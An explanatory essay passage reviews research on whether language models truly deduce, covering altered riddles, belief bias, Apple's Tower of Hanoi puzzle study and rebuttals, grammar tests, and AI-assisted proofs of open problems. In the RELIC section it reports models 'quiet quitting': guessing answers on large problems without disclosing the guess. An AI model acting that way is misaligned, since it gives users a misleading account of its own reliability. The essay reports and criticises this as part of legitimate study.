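When a problem had impossible premises, the models usually calculated an answer anyway. That can be valid deduction, since a conclusion can follow from false premises. If a baker works 30 hours a day and makes 10 loaves an hour, it follows that the baker makes 300 loaves a day. A helpful assistant should still point out that a day has only 24 hours. Failing to do so is a weakness in checking whether premises are true, not in deduction.

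The test may also exaggerate the weakness. The prompt told the models to return a final number, which discourages objections, and o4-mini and Gemini gave only the answer, so their responses would not have shown whether they had detected a flaw in the question. GPT-4o-mini, one of the four models tested, graded the responses to these questions, and Golsefid did not check its grades against human ones. Oddly, Phi4-mini was the best at spotting impossible premises, despite being by far the weakest at solving the original problems.

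## Problems whose wording points to the wrong answer

When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed the names and numbers in a school problem, the usual method still gave the right answer. In *The Riddle Riddle* (2026), Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues at Princeton University instead changed familiar riddles so that the usual answer became wrong.

In one example, a cowboy arrives in town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday. The puzzle is how he did this, and the answer is that his horse is named Friday. In the altered version, he leaves on Monday, which is three days after Friday, so there is no trick.

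A model that had learned to look for a trick in any text that resembles a riddle would do well on the first version and badly on the second. For that model, the riddle form would be a statistical feature, like the number of rules in SimpleLogic.

### Thirty riddles with the trick removed

The researchers collected 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. (In the cowboy pair they actually tested, the day was Sunday and the stay was one night.) They gave all 60 questions to nine models ten times each, asking for one definitive answer and a one-sentence explanation. They also recruited 100 adults, who each answered three original and three altered riddles on paper with no time limit. They accepted unexpected answers that worked, such as a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday.

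The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with the results of a memory test.

| | Real riddles | Altered riddles | Riddles recalled almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7 | 34.6 | 43 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0 | 86.0 | 43 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0 | 43.3 | 30 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8 | 57.4 | 10 |
| Average of all nine models | 84.9 | 50.7 | 25 |
| People | 50.5 | 80.5 | not tested |

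In 90.8% of their wrong answers to altered riddles, the models answered as if there were a trick. People who got a real riddle wrong had usually made the opposite mistake and taken it literally.

The comparison is not quite fair to the models. The researchers excluded the few answers from people who already knew the riddle, but kept the models' answers to riddles the models knew. A person who knows the story of the horse called Friday might also give that answer too quickly. The altered questions still include "How is this possible?", which suggests that something needs explaining. But people answered four out of five correctly, so the questions can't have been very misleading.

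To test memory, the researchers gave each model the first 40% of the words of a real riddle and asked it to continue the text exactly. When a model's recall of a riddle was one standard deviation higher, its odds of solving that riddle were 43% higher, but its odds of solving the altered version were 24% lower. This is good evidence that remembered answers interfered, because confusing wording alone would not readily explain why models did worse on the altered versions of riddles they remembered better.

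Remembering a riddle didn't always lead to the mistake, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro recalled as many riddles as Claude Opus 4.6, yet it looked for a trick in only about 3% of the altered ones. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that models do not check whether a question needs a trick, which fits most of the nine models but not Gemini 3.1 Pro.

None of the models used extended reasoning, so the study measured quick answers. Longer reasoning might help, but it can also introduce errors. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version of Fibonacci's problem about multiplying rabbits in which the first pair is "permanently infertile". A non-reasoning model correctly answered that the number of rabbits stays the same, but a reasoning model treated the infertility as temporary and calculated the usual series.

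It is hard to tell how common such failures are. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (2025) presents a collection of famous puzzles edited to be trivial, including one about 12 coins that are all counterfeit. But the puzzle writers had instructions to check that large models still gave the original puzzle's answer, so the collection favours puzzles that models fail.

Newer models are very good at real riddles. In *Puzzling-Bench* (2026), a test of nine models including GPT-6.1 and Claude Opus 5.5, at least one model solved 72 of 75 riddles. This result does not show whether these models would notice when a riddle has been changed to remove its trick.

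### Valid arguments with false conclusions

Solving a riddle depends mostly on how one reads it. To test deduction more directly, psychologists use arguments whose logic conflicts with what people know about the world:

> All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk.

> All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers.

The first argument is valid and the second is not. Under the fact rule from the robins and whale example, an argument counts as valid if its conclusion is true, so the rule gets both wrong. Psychologists call the tendency to judge arguments this way belief bias.

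The classic experiments are by Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*. Both logic and belief strongly affected people's judgments, and belief mattered more when the argument was invalid. People accepted an invalid argument about 90% of the time if its conclusion was believable. One proposed explanation, which *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* calls selective scrutiny, is that people accept believable conclusions uncritically and examine an argument properly only when its conclusion seems wrong.

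In *Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2024) gave newly written arguments to people and to models such as GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2. Both people and models were more accurate when the logically correct answer matched what people tend to believe.

The team also used the Wason selection task, in which four cards show D, F, 3 and 7. Each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the task is to pick the cards you must turn over to test the rule "if a card has a D on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The answer is D and 7, because a D on the back of the 7 would break the rule. Most people choose 3 instead of 7, and in an earlier study even academic mathematicians were right less than half the time. People do much better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21 and the cards show "beer",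 "soda", "25" and "16". Large models also did better with realistic rules, and they generally outperformed people.

More recent models show much less belief bias. In *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025) tested 14 models on 160 arguments. On average, the models were 10.8 points more accurate when logic and belief agreed than when they conflicted.

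That average is unreliable because the team counted nonsense conclusions, such as "some zimons are not glorps", as unbelievable. As a result, 64 of the 82 arguments in the "agree" group were invalid, and only 20 of the 78 in the "conflict" group were. A model that called every argument invalid would seem to have a bias of 52 points. Llama 3.2 3B, which had the largest measured bias at 46.9 points, rejected most of the valid arguments.

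Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the best models, judged 100% of the "agree" arguments and 99.2% of the "conflict" arguments correctly. It also gave the same verdict on 99% of the arguments when the researchers replaced the subject matter with nonsense words, swapped the order of the premises, or did both. It therefore passed the test illustrated by Dana's key and Malk's dreek.

Small models still have trouble with these problems. *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) reports that subject matter strongly affected Qwen3 4B in a competition. The organisers had balanced 960 arguments by both validity and believability, according to *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026). Qwen3 4B was more useful when it only translated the sentences into formulas and a theorem prover did the deduction.

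### The same logic in unfamiliar words

A model might judge such arguments correctly because their form is familiar. In *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover*, Borah, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) therefore rewrote problems, aiming to make the wording unfamiliar without changing the logic. Their test has 1,108 questions on formal logic, family relations, number series and directions. The table gives percentage accuracy before and after rewriting, for prompts with no examples and no request to think step by step.

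| Task | GPT-5 | o4-mini | QwQ-32B | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 98 → 56 | 92 → 68 | 77 → 61 | 82 → 69 |
| Family relations (harder rewrites) | 52 → 45 | 69 → 41 | 42 → 19 | 49 → 21 |
| Number series | 77 → 60 | 60 → 57 | 55 → 53 | 28 → 6 |
| Directions | 64 → 44 | 62 → 45 | 59 → 37 | 29 → 17 |

The researchers report an average relative drop of 28.8% across all tasks and three prompt styles, equivalent to a fall from 80% to 57% correct. This figure matches the average for the four models in the table. Including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which lost about 46%, would raise the average to roughly a third.

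Some of the rewrites change the logic. In one example, "A is the brother of B" becomes a statement that A is the husband of B's sister-in-law. But a sister-in-law can be the sister of B's spouse, in which case A need not be B's brother and the original answer no longer follows. Two students scored up to 99% on the test, so they must have understood the questions as intended, but a model that noticed the ambiguity could lose marks for it.

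The number series, by contrast, test decoding as well as pattern finding. The researchers replaced numbers with planet names or with the output of MD5, a function that turns any text into 32 random-looking characters. A model has to decode these before it can look for a pattern, and the scrambled competition problems already showed that decoding is itself difficult.

The directions problems are a better test. The rewrites add detours that cancel out, such as 6 km north and later 6 km south. The four models lost between 27% and 41% of their original accuracy. But longer routes require more steps, and the original scores were surprisingly low for such simple problems. The scoring method may partly explain the low scores, because it required an answer to match the expected wording after minor adjustments.

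GPT-5's accuracy fell by 42 points on the formal logic task, which is the most relevant to deduction. The rewrites used equivalences such as double negation to turn simple statements into convoluted ones. In one answer, GPT-5 reversed an if-then statement inside a negated sentence. The premises implied that selling over a million copies was sufficient to put a game in the top ten, but the model treated it as necessary instead. The unfamiliar wording seems to have caused this logical error.

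This test has small flaws too. The rewritten version of "humans are mammals" also implies that something exists that is not an animal. But this only adds to the premises, so any conclusion that followed before still follows. The result is fairly good evidence that in 2025 even a strong reasoning model did not reliably recognise the same logic in different words.

### Where textbook logic and everyday reasoning disagree

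The tests so far use formal logic as the standard. Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?*, studied arguments for which textbook logic and ordinary conversation seem to give different answers. They wrote 200 problems covering ten types of argument and asked four reasoning models and three non-reasoning models whether the second statement in each problem follows from the first. They told the non-reasoning models to reason step by step.

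The last two columns show how often the models gave the everyday answer. Each range runs from the lowest-scoring model to the highest. Each row covers the example and other arguments of the same kind.

| Example | Textbook logic | Everyday reasoning | Reasoning models | Non-reasoning models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| If it rains, the ground is wet. It is raining. So the ground is wet. | yes | yes | 100% | 99–100% |
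| You must tell the truth. So you must tell the truth or lie. | yes | no | 2.5–22.5% | 25–67% |
| You may have cake or fruit. So you may have cake. | no | yes | 12–40% | 48–93% |
| It is raining. So it is raining and it is cold. | no | no | 100% | 81–100% |

In textbook logic, "A or B" is true whenever A is true, so a duty to tell the truth is also a duty to tell the truth or lie. In conversation, telling someone that they must tell the truth or lie suggests that lying would be acceptable. People also usually take "you may have cake or fruit" to mean that they can choose either, but in standard logic it means only that at least one of them is allowed, and that one might be the fruit.

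Reasoning models were even more consistent on a type of argument that sounds absurd. One example starts from the fact that 2 + 2 is not 5, and concludes that if 2 + 2 is 5, then a blue car is outside. Textbook logic counts an if-then statement as false only when its first part is true and its second part false, so this argument is valid. The models gave the everyday answer, "no", to only 1.3% of such problems.

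This is the reverse of belief bias, in which the subject matter leads the reasoner away from the logical form. The models followed the logical form and ignored what a speaker would normally mean. Their answers are correct deductions in the textbook system, so they are not evidence that models are unable to deduce. If there is a mistake, it is in how the models translated words such as "or", "if" and "may" into logic before the deduction.

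That choice may still be a habit from training. Ozeki and colleagues compared two pairs of models, each with a reasoning and a non-reasoning version built from the same base model. When the textbook and everyday usage gave different answers, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B followed the textbook 72% of the time and everyday usage 28%. The non-reasoning version followed the textbook 32% of the time and everyday usage 59%. The difference between the two Olmo 3.1 versions was similar. Training on mathematics and science may teach a model to treat "does B follow from A?" as a logic exercise, much as the wording of a riddle leads many models to look for a trick.

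Instructions only partly changed this habit. When asked to use formal logic, the reasoning models gave the textbook answer at least 92% of the time. When asked what people would naturally infer, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models still gave the textbook answer almost half the time.

The researchers took the everyday answers from the literature in logic and linguistics and did not check them with people. Some of these answers are debatable. For example, the researchers accept the inference "It might be raining. Therefore, it might not be raining", but many people would probably say that the first statement only suggests the second. All seven models were open-weight, so the leading commercial systems may behave differently.

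### Whether people match patterns too

If people deduce and models only match patterns, irrelevant details should mislead models much more than people. Belief bias is already evidence against this prediction. Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) tested it in *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* by comparing 142 people with 46 models on 433 short problems about everyday situations.

In one problem, coffee is on the table, Ali turns on the stove, and people are asked whether the coffee gets warmer or colder. It gets colder, because it isn't on the stove, and 79% of people said so. When the researchers replaced "coffee" with "stew", fewer than 1% did. In another problem, Chicago is north of Ali, who then turns around. Chicago is still to the north, but people answered problems of this kind correctly only 64% of the time, and 58% of the time when the object was nearby, such as a painting.

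People answered 71% of the problems correctly. A second group, who saw the same problems twice, tended to repeat their mistakes, so carelessness cannot explain all the errors. Many models did poorly on the same kinds of problems as people. The accuracy of Gemma 4 12B, the model most similar to people, had a correlation of 0.89 with human accuracy across kinds of problem. The correlation was 0.40 across problems that differed only in an irrelevant word such as "coffee" or "stew".

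The researchers then looked inside Gemma at its attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. They replaced a head's activity with its activity on a slightly different problem. Some heads affected the answer mainly when the subject matter changed, for example from a painting to a mountain, and others mainly when the relation changed, for example from north to south. Switching off the subject-matter heads quickly made the model behave less like people, while switching off the relation heads had less effect than switching off randomly chosen heads.

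Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning. They argue that the standard critics apply to language models would imply that people don't "really reason" either.

On another reading, both people and models have an abstract ability that they use inconsistently. Mitchell drew this distinction between competence and performance. Studdiford and Lupyan accept that their results don't rule out such an ability. Gemma had attention heads that responded to abstract relations, and a person who gets the painting question wrong can reconsider it and see the mistake.

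The evidence from people's answers is stronger than the evidence from inside the model. People also make errors because of irrelevant details, so such errors alone cannot prove that a system is unable to deduce. The experiment on attention heads provides no direct evidence about human brains, and its result was partly predictable, because if a model's errors vary with the subject matter, the heads that carry information about the subject matter are likely to be involved.

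Some of the human errors may come from how people interpret the problem rather than from faulty reasoning. A reader who learns that Ali turned on the stove may assume that Ali wanted to heat the stew, just as a reader may assume that the five small kiwis matter. When more than 99% of people give the same "wrong" answer, they have probably understood the situation differently from the researchers.

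The most accurate models, DeepSeek-R1 (90%) and GPT-5.2 (87%), were less like people because they avoided mistakes that people often made. It is unclear whether these models reason more abstractly or have learned better patterns, because the researchers couldn't inspect their internal workings. Human mistakes don't reliably predict a model's mistakes. Gemma shared many of people's mistakes about everyday situations, but most of the models in the Princeton study struggled with the altered riddles that people found easy.

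## Puzzles made longer step by step

A riddle or a syllogism takes only a few steps to solve, however strange its wording. Another way to test deduction is to make a problem bigger while keeping its rules and wording, so that the same method takes more steps. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), a team at Apple that included several of the people behind GSM-Symbolic, did this with four puzzles in *The Illusion of Thinking*. They reported that the accuracy of leading reasoning models fell to near zero once the puzzles passed a certain size. The study drew many objections, and in November 2025 the team published a revised version that responded to them.

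### The Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles

The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks on the first peg, with the largest at the bottom. The solver has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a disk on a smaller one.

In the Tower of Hanoi, the same method works for any number of disks. To shift *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, then moves the other *n* − 1 on top of it. It moves each stack of *n* − 1 disks in the same way. One disk takes one move, so two disks take 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 moves, three take 3 + 1 + 3 = 7, and *n* disks take at least 2^*n* − 1. Each extra disk roughly doubles the length of the solution, but the rules stay the same.

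| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size by which accuracy had collapsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to the third peg | 2^*n* − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a strip with one empty cell, moving only forwards | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents over a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there | grows roughly in line with *n* | 3 pairs (11 moves) |
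| Blocks World | Restack *n* blocks in a given order, moving only top blocks | grows roughly in line with *n* | 30 blocks |

The models had to write out every move without running code, and a simulator checked the list. A single illegal move counted as failure. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and most could write up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The team also compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with its non-reasoning version, DeepSeek-V3.

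On small puzzles, the non-reasoning versions matched or beat the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Given two disks, for example, Claude found the three-move solution at once and then went through it six more times before answering. The reasoning models did clearly better on medium-sized puzzles, but both kinds scored zero on large ones.

The reasoning models wrote more tokens before answering as the puzzles grew. Near the point where their accuracy collapsed, they began to write fewer, even though most were well below the token limit. The drop was largest for OpenAI's o3-mini and smaller for Claude.

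Shojaee and colleagues then added the solution method to the prompt as pseudocode, and the models' accuracy still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. They found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But the method for the Tower of Hanoi is in many textbooks. If the models already knew it, repeating it in the prompt would not help, so this result suggests that they had trouble carrying out the method, not that they lacked it.

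To answer that objection, the team repeated the test with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and got the same result. But their pseudocode for Checker Jumping just tries every legal move in turn and backtracks from dead ends. The model still has to do the whole search, so this was not a fair test of whether models can follow a method.

### How small errors add up

Even a solver that knows the method will tend to fail on long puzzles if it sometimes makes mistakes. If it gets each move right independently with probability *p*, it gets all *L* moves right with probability *p*^*L*.

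| Disks | Moves | 99% accuracy per move | 99.9% | 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% | 99% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 0% | 2% | 66% |

A solver that gets 99.9% of moves right would solve 88% of Tower of Hanoi puzzles with 7 disks but only 36% of those with 10. The drop looks sudden because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, and any of them could be wrong. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the 8-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves, and none with 9 disks. Its 8-disk score corresponds to 99.3% accuracy per move. At that rate it would solve about 3% of 9-disk puzzles, or fewer than one in 25 attempts, so a score of zero is not surprising.

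This matters because people often take a sudden collapse as evidence of pattern matching. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) proposes that performance should decline gradually with real algorithmic reasoning and abruptly with pattern matching. But the paper also gives the formula above, which shows that a solver with the right algorithm and a constant rate of slips would collapse abruptly too.

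The errors themselves tell us more than the shape of the curve:

| | If the solver knows the method but slips | If the solver lacks the method |
|---|---|---|
| Errors per move as the puzzle grows | About the same | More |
| Where different attempts go wrong | Scattered | At the same decisions |
| Majority vote over several attempts | Removes most errors | Doesn't help |
| Supplying the method | Doesn't help | Helps |

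In Apple's data, the first wrong move with 8 disks typically came after 40 to 50 moves. If the models averaged one slip every 45 moves at every size, they would solve a 5-disk puzzle only about half the time, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was almost perfect with 5 disks. The error rate per move must therefore have risen as the puzzle grew, so a constant rate of slips can't be the whole explanation.

Forty correct moves also don't prove that a model has the general method. The first 31 moves of an 8-disk Tower of Hanoi solution only move the top five disks, so a model that had learned just the small solutions could get that far. *BeyondBench* (2025) describes a somewhat similar failure. Qwen3-4B, a small model, made 22 correct moves on a 7-disk puzzle, then an illegal one that put disk 5 on top of disk 3. More illegal moves followed, and its output described the puzzle as finished at move 63, which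 is the number of moves needed for six disks, not the 127 needed for seven.

### Output limits and impossible crossings

An early reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), written mostly by Claude Opus, blamed the design of the tests. One objection was that long solutions might not fit within the output limit. But at about 10 tokens per move, a 12-disk Tower of Hanoi solution fits within 64,000 tokens, and the models collapsed at 8 or 9 disks. Lawsen acknowledged this but argued that models cut their answers short anyway, quoting one output: "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here".

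That may explain some failures on the largest puzzles. But stopping early is different from making a wrong move, and Shojaee and colleagues replied that the models made the wrong moves long before the end. They also removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports no cut-off answers when Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models wrote Tower of Hanoi solutions in one go.

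Splitting the output into short pieces did not solve the problem either. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time and started each new prompt from the position it had reached. The model still began to fail at about 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns had trouble from 4 disks on and often moved disks back and forth endlessly. Part of the difficulty may be that the textbook method starts from a full stack, so a solver that resumes in the middle first has to work out how far through the method it is.

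Lawsen's objection to the River Crossing test was stronger. Apple had included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, which have no solution, and the models had scored zero on them. In the revision, the Apple team kept only puzzles with fewer than six pairs and pointed out that most models already failed with three pairs.

Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better when Dellibarda Varela and colleagues gave it only solvable river-crossing puzzles. It had little trouble with two or three pairs and a boat for two, and it reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes almost 200 crossings. The hardest cases had four or five pairs and a boat for three.

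In River Crossing, the longest puzzles were not the hardest. With a boat that holds four, a solver can repeat one routine, in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back, without separating anyone from their agent. With five pairs and a boat that holds three, no such routine exists and the solver has to search. Lawsen made a similar point about Apple's comparison between puzzles, arguing that each Tower of Hanoi move is easy to work out, however many there are, whereas a short puzzle can require a lot of search.

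Models managed about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but only about four in River Crossing. Shojaee and colleagues suggested another explanation for this gap, that large River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. This suggestion is the part of their study most relevant to the argument about training data, but they couldn't test it without access to that data. The search explanation also fits the result.

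### Writing a program instead

Lawsen also asked several models to write a function in the programming language Lua that would print the solution for 15 disks. Writing out all 32,767 moves would have taken more than 300,000 tokens. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 wrote correct programs almost every time, in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran only a few trials.

Shojaee and colleagues replied that this does not test reasoning. Programs for these puzzles are probably in the training data, and a student who solves an integral with software has not shown that they understand integration.

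A correct program shows that the model can produce the general method, so it didn't fail to list the moves for lack of a method. But the model may have recalled the program from its training data, so the test doesn't show that it can deduce a method. A better test would be to have the model write a program that solves a puzzle with new rules. Whether the model recalled or deduced the method hardly matters to a user who just needs the answer, because a correct program lists the moves without errors.

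### One move at a time

In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) separated planning from execution more carefully. They put a complete strategy in the prompt, including a rule for choosing the next move from any position. For every move, they used a fresh prompt that gave only the current position alongside the strategy and asked for one move and the resulting position.

In the Tower of Hanoi, o4-mini's errors were spread fairly evenly across moves, and no move had an error rate above 8% for puzzles of up to 12 disks. Voting works well against errors like these. If each answer had an 8% chance of being wrong, the majority of 15 independent answers would be wrong about six times in a million. Pushkin and Abbé cite a 2025 project by Meyerson and colleagues that used a similar system, voting on each move, to complete a million-step Tower of Hanoi without an error.

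In Checker Jumping, by contrast, models got most moves right almost every time, but o4-mini and GPT-5.2 each failed more than half the time on a few particular moves of the larger puzzles. Voting can't fix these errors, because most of the votes are wrong. The prompt included the method, although the table above would suggest that a missing method caused the errors. In these errors, o4-mini had usually chosen the right move but copied the board incorrectly. When a move added a red checker to a long row of red ones, it tended to leave one out, while GPT-5.2 tended to add an extra blue one. Errors that recur in the same place can therefore come from a weakness in handling text rather than from faulty logic.

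Asking for the next eight moves and combining overlapping predictions solved much of the problem. GPT-5.2 then completed 80% of puzzles with 17 checkers of each colour, which take 323 moves. In Apple's study, the models' accuracy had collapsed at 4 of each colour, although those models had to find the moves themselves and write them in one go.

Without this kind of help, recent models still fail on larger puzzles. Utsho and colleagues tested six models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, on nine puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but dropped abruptly as they grew, often by more than 50%, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The study doesn't include the leading models of late 2026, and it tested models without any outside check on their steps. In a long machine-checked proof, by contrast, a proof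 checker can catch each error.

### Does this string obey the grammar?

Nobody can blame a long list of moves when the answer is just yes or no. Petty, Hu and colleagues, in *RELIC* (2026), gave models a made-up grammar and a string of symbols and asked whether the grammar could produce the string. A small grammar might have these rules:

- S becomes A B
- A becomes "t43" or "t51"
- B becomes "t66"

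Starting from S, the example grammar can produce "t43 t66" and "t51 t66" but not "t66 t43". The real grammars had up to 500 rules that turn one symbol into two, and the strings had up to 50 symbols. A program generated them at random, so the models could not have memorised the answers.

The researchers tested eight models in April and May 2025. Guessing would score 50%. OpenAI's o3 did best with 70.4%, followed by GPT-4.1-mini with 63.4% and o4-mini with 59.2%. Most models did well with small grammars and short strings, but all fell to about chance on the largest grammars.

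As in Apple's puzzles, the models wrote more tokens as the strings grew and then fewer, peaking at only about a tenth of their limit. Here the researchers could also read how the three GPT-4.1 models worked. On short strings, these models usually applied the rules. On longer ones, they increasingly guessed from features such as length, according to GPT-5, which classified the answers. One model rejected a string for lacking a symbol that wasn't in the grammar. This resembles BERT's use of the number of rules in SimpleLogic, except that these models used the right method when the problem was small.

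Giving up on the largest problems can be reasonable. The number of steps in the standard method grows with the number of rules times the cube of the string's length. For 500 rules and 50 symbols, that product is 62.5 million, and no model could write out anything close to that many steps. The problem is that the models answered yes or no without saying that they had guessed, which Petty and colleagues call "quiet quitting". They suspect that o3 and o4-mini do the same because their token counts follow the same pattern, but OpenAI hides the full reasoning of those models.

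### A model that solves only the hard puzzles

In most of these tests, models did better on smaller problems, but the journalist Aatish Bhatia trained a model that does the opposite. *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) uses the 15 puzzle, in which the player slides 15 numbered tiles around a 4 × 4 grid until they are in order. Bhatia had an ordinary algorithm solve a million random boards, wrote each board and its solution as a sequence of tokens, and trained a small GPT-style model from scratch to predict the next token.

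The model solved 99.9% of new random boards, and it made exactly the same moves as the algorithm on 2,996 of 3,000. It can't have memorised the solutions, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion possible boards. But when Bhatia gave it a board one move from being solved, it made a few wrong moves and then tried to slide a tile that couldn't move. It also failed on a board that was already solved, where it only had to output the token for "finished". It gave its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

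Random boards are almost always well scrambled. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million training boards probably included none. The generator could produce these easy boards, but so rarely that they were out-of-distribution in practice.

Every training solution passed through a board one move from the end, so the model had been trained a million times to finish from such a board. But that board always came after a long series of moves, never at the start. A procedure that depended only on where the tiles are would have worked in both cases. The model's procedure also depended on where the board appeared in the text, much as the networks in the two-hop experiments could use a fact in one step but not in the other.

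Training on a puzzle does not always enable a model to solve problems outside the training distribution. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) describes small models trained on Apple's four puzzles. The best one solved 81% of Blocks World problems with 8 to 10 blocks, which were outside the training distribution. None of the models solved any Tower of Hanoi or River Crossing problems outside it, and the only Checker Jumping boards they solved there needed no moves.

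## Open problems proved, elementary questions missed

Apple's puzzles all had known solutions, which the models failed to carry out when they took many steps. In November 2026, AI systems solved open problems. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with the company's model Claude. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979. These proofs are the strongest evidence against the claim that a system trained on text cannot deduce.

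The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns how often prime numbers occur. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below one million, and the true number is 78,498. The hypothesis implies that the formula's error grows hardly faster than the square root of the upper limit of the count. Williams (2026) writes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

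VP ≠ VNP is about how much arithmetic a calculation requires. To find the permanent of a square table of numbers, you multiply one number from each row, with no two from the same column, and add up the products for every possible choice. The determinant adds up the same products but gives half of them a minus sign. For the table with rows 1 2 3, 4 5 6 and 7 8 9, Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, calculates a permanent of 450 and a determinant of 0.

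A table with 20 rows has more than two billion billion such products. The determinant has a shortcut that avoids computing them all. Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026) explains that even the best known method for the permanent takes work that keeps doubling as the table grows. The new proofs show that no method using only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent while keeping the work within a fixed power of the table's size.

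### What a proof checker does

All these proofs came with versions in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematics precisely enough for a computer to check. A Lean proof starts from axioms and definitions, and a program called the kernel checks that each later step follows from earlier ones by one of a small, fixed set of rules. Given the argument about Dana's key, the kernel would check that one premise has the form "every A has a B", that another makes Dana an A, and that the conclusion gives her a B. It would check the argument about Malk's dreek in the same way. A proof that the kernel accepts is therefore a deduction in the full sense, whether a person or a model wrote it.

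People can still misread what a checker has accepted. A file might define "prime" oddly and so prove a different theorem from the one in its title, or it might contain a hidden assumption. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers ruled out both problems within a day. Mathlib, Lean's shared library, already contained an expert-vetted statement of the hypothesis, and two separate programs confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Several checkers, written in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

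Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. The first version of the proof had about 17 million lines. A version from November 25 has 76,000, so the original was more than 200 times as long as it needed to be.

### Why the proof can't be a memory

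A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. The closest thing to an earlier proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was a draft of more than 900 pages by the mathematician Alessandro Maria Masullo, who had shown it to colleagues some months before. But Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes the draft as a distinct argument and, by Masullo's own account, far from ready. Anthropic also produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, but in that case the mathematics was already known and only the checking was new.

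The Riemann proof uses a great deal of published mathematics. Alpöge says it descends from an argument by Stepanov, which settles a version of the problem with polynomials in place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument relies on multiplicity, the number of times a polynomial has the same zero. Mathematicians detect multiplicity by differentiating, but whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of differentiation. Ideas from a simpler problem led Alpöge and Claude to try imitating it with a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude suggested making the chain √X links long for a sum of length X. Alpöge expected this one line to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs".

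This could still be pattern matching in the strict sense of Chang and colleagues, who define it as swapping fragments that behaved alike in training. Outsiders can't test that, because they don't have the training data. But if chains of swaps can reach a proof that people had missed for 167 years, then pattern matching can produce deductions, and the argument that language models can't deduce because they only match patterns fails.

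### Who did what

By his own account, Alpöge played an important part. In the note that Mowshowitz quotes, he says he planned to combine two ideas from a simpler "toy" setting and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline runs from October 6, when OpenAI announced a related result, to November 16, but he had been preparing for much longer. In a passage that Borretti (2026) quotes in *Re*, he says he had secretly planned since his student days to work on the problem and had tried to learn every tool that might help.

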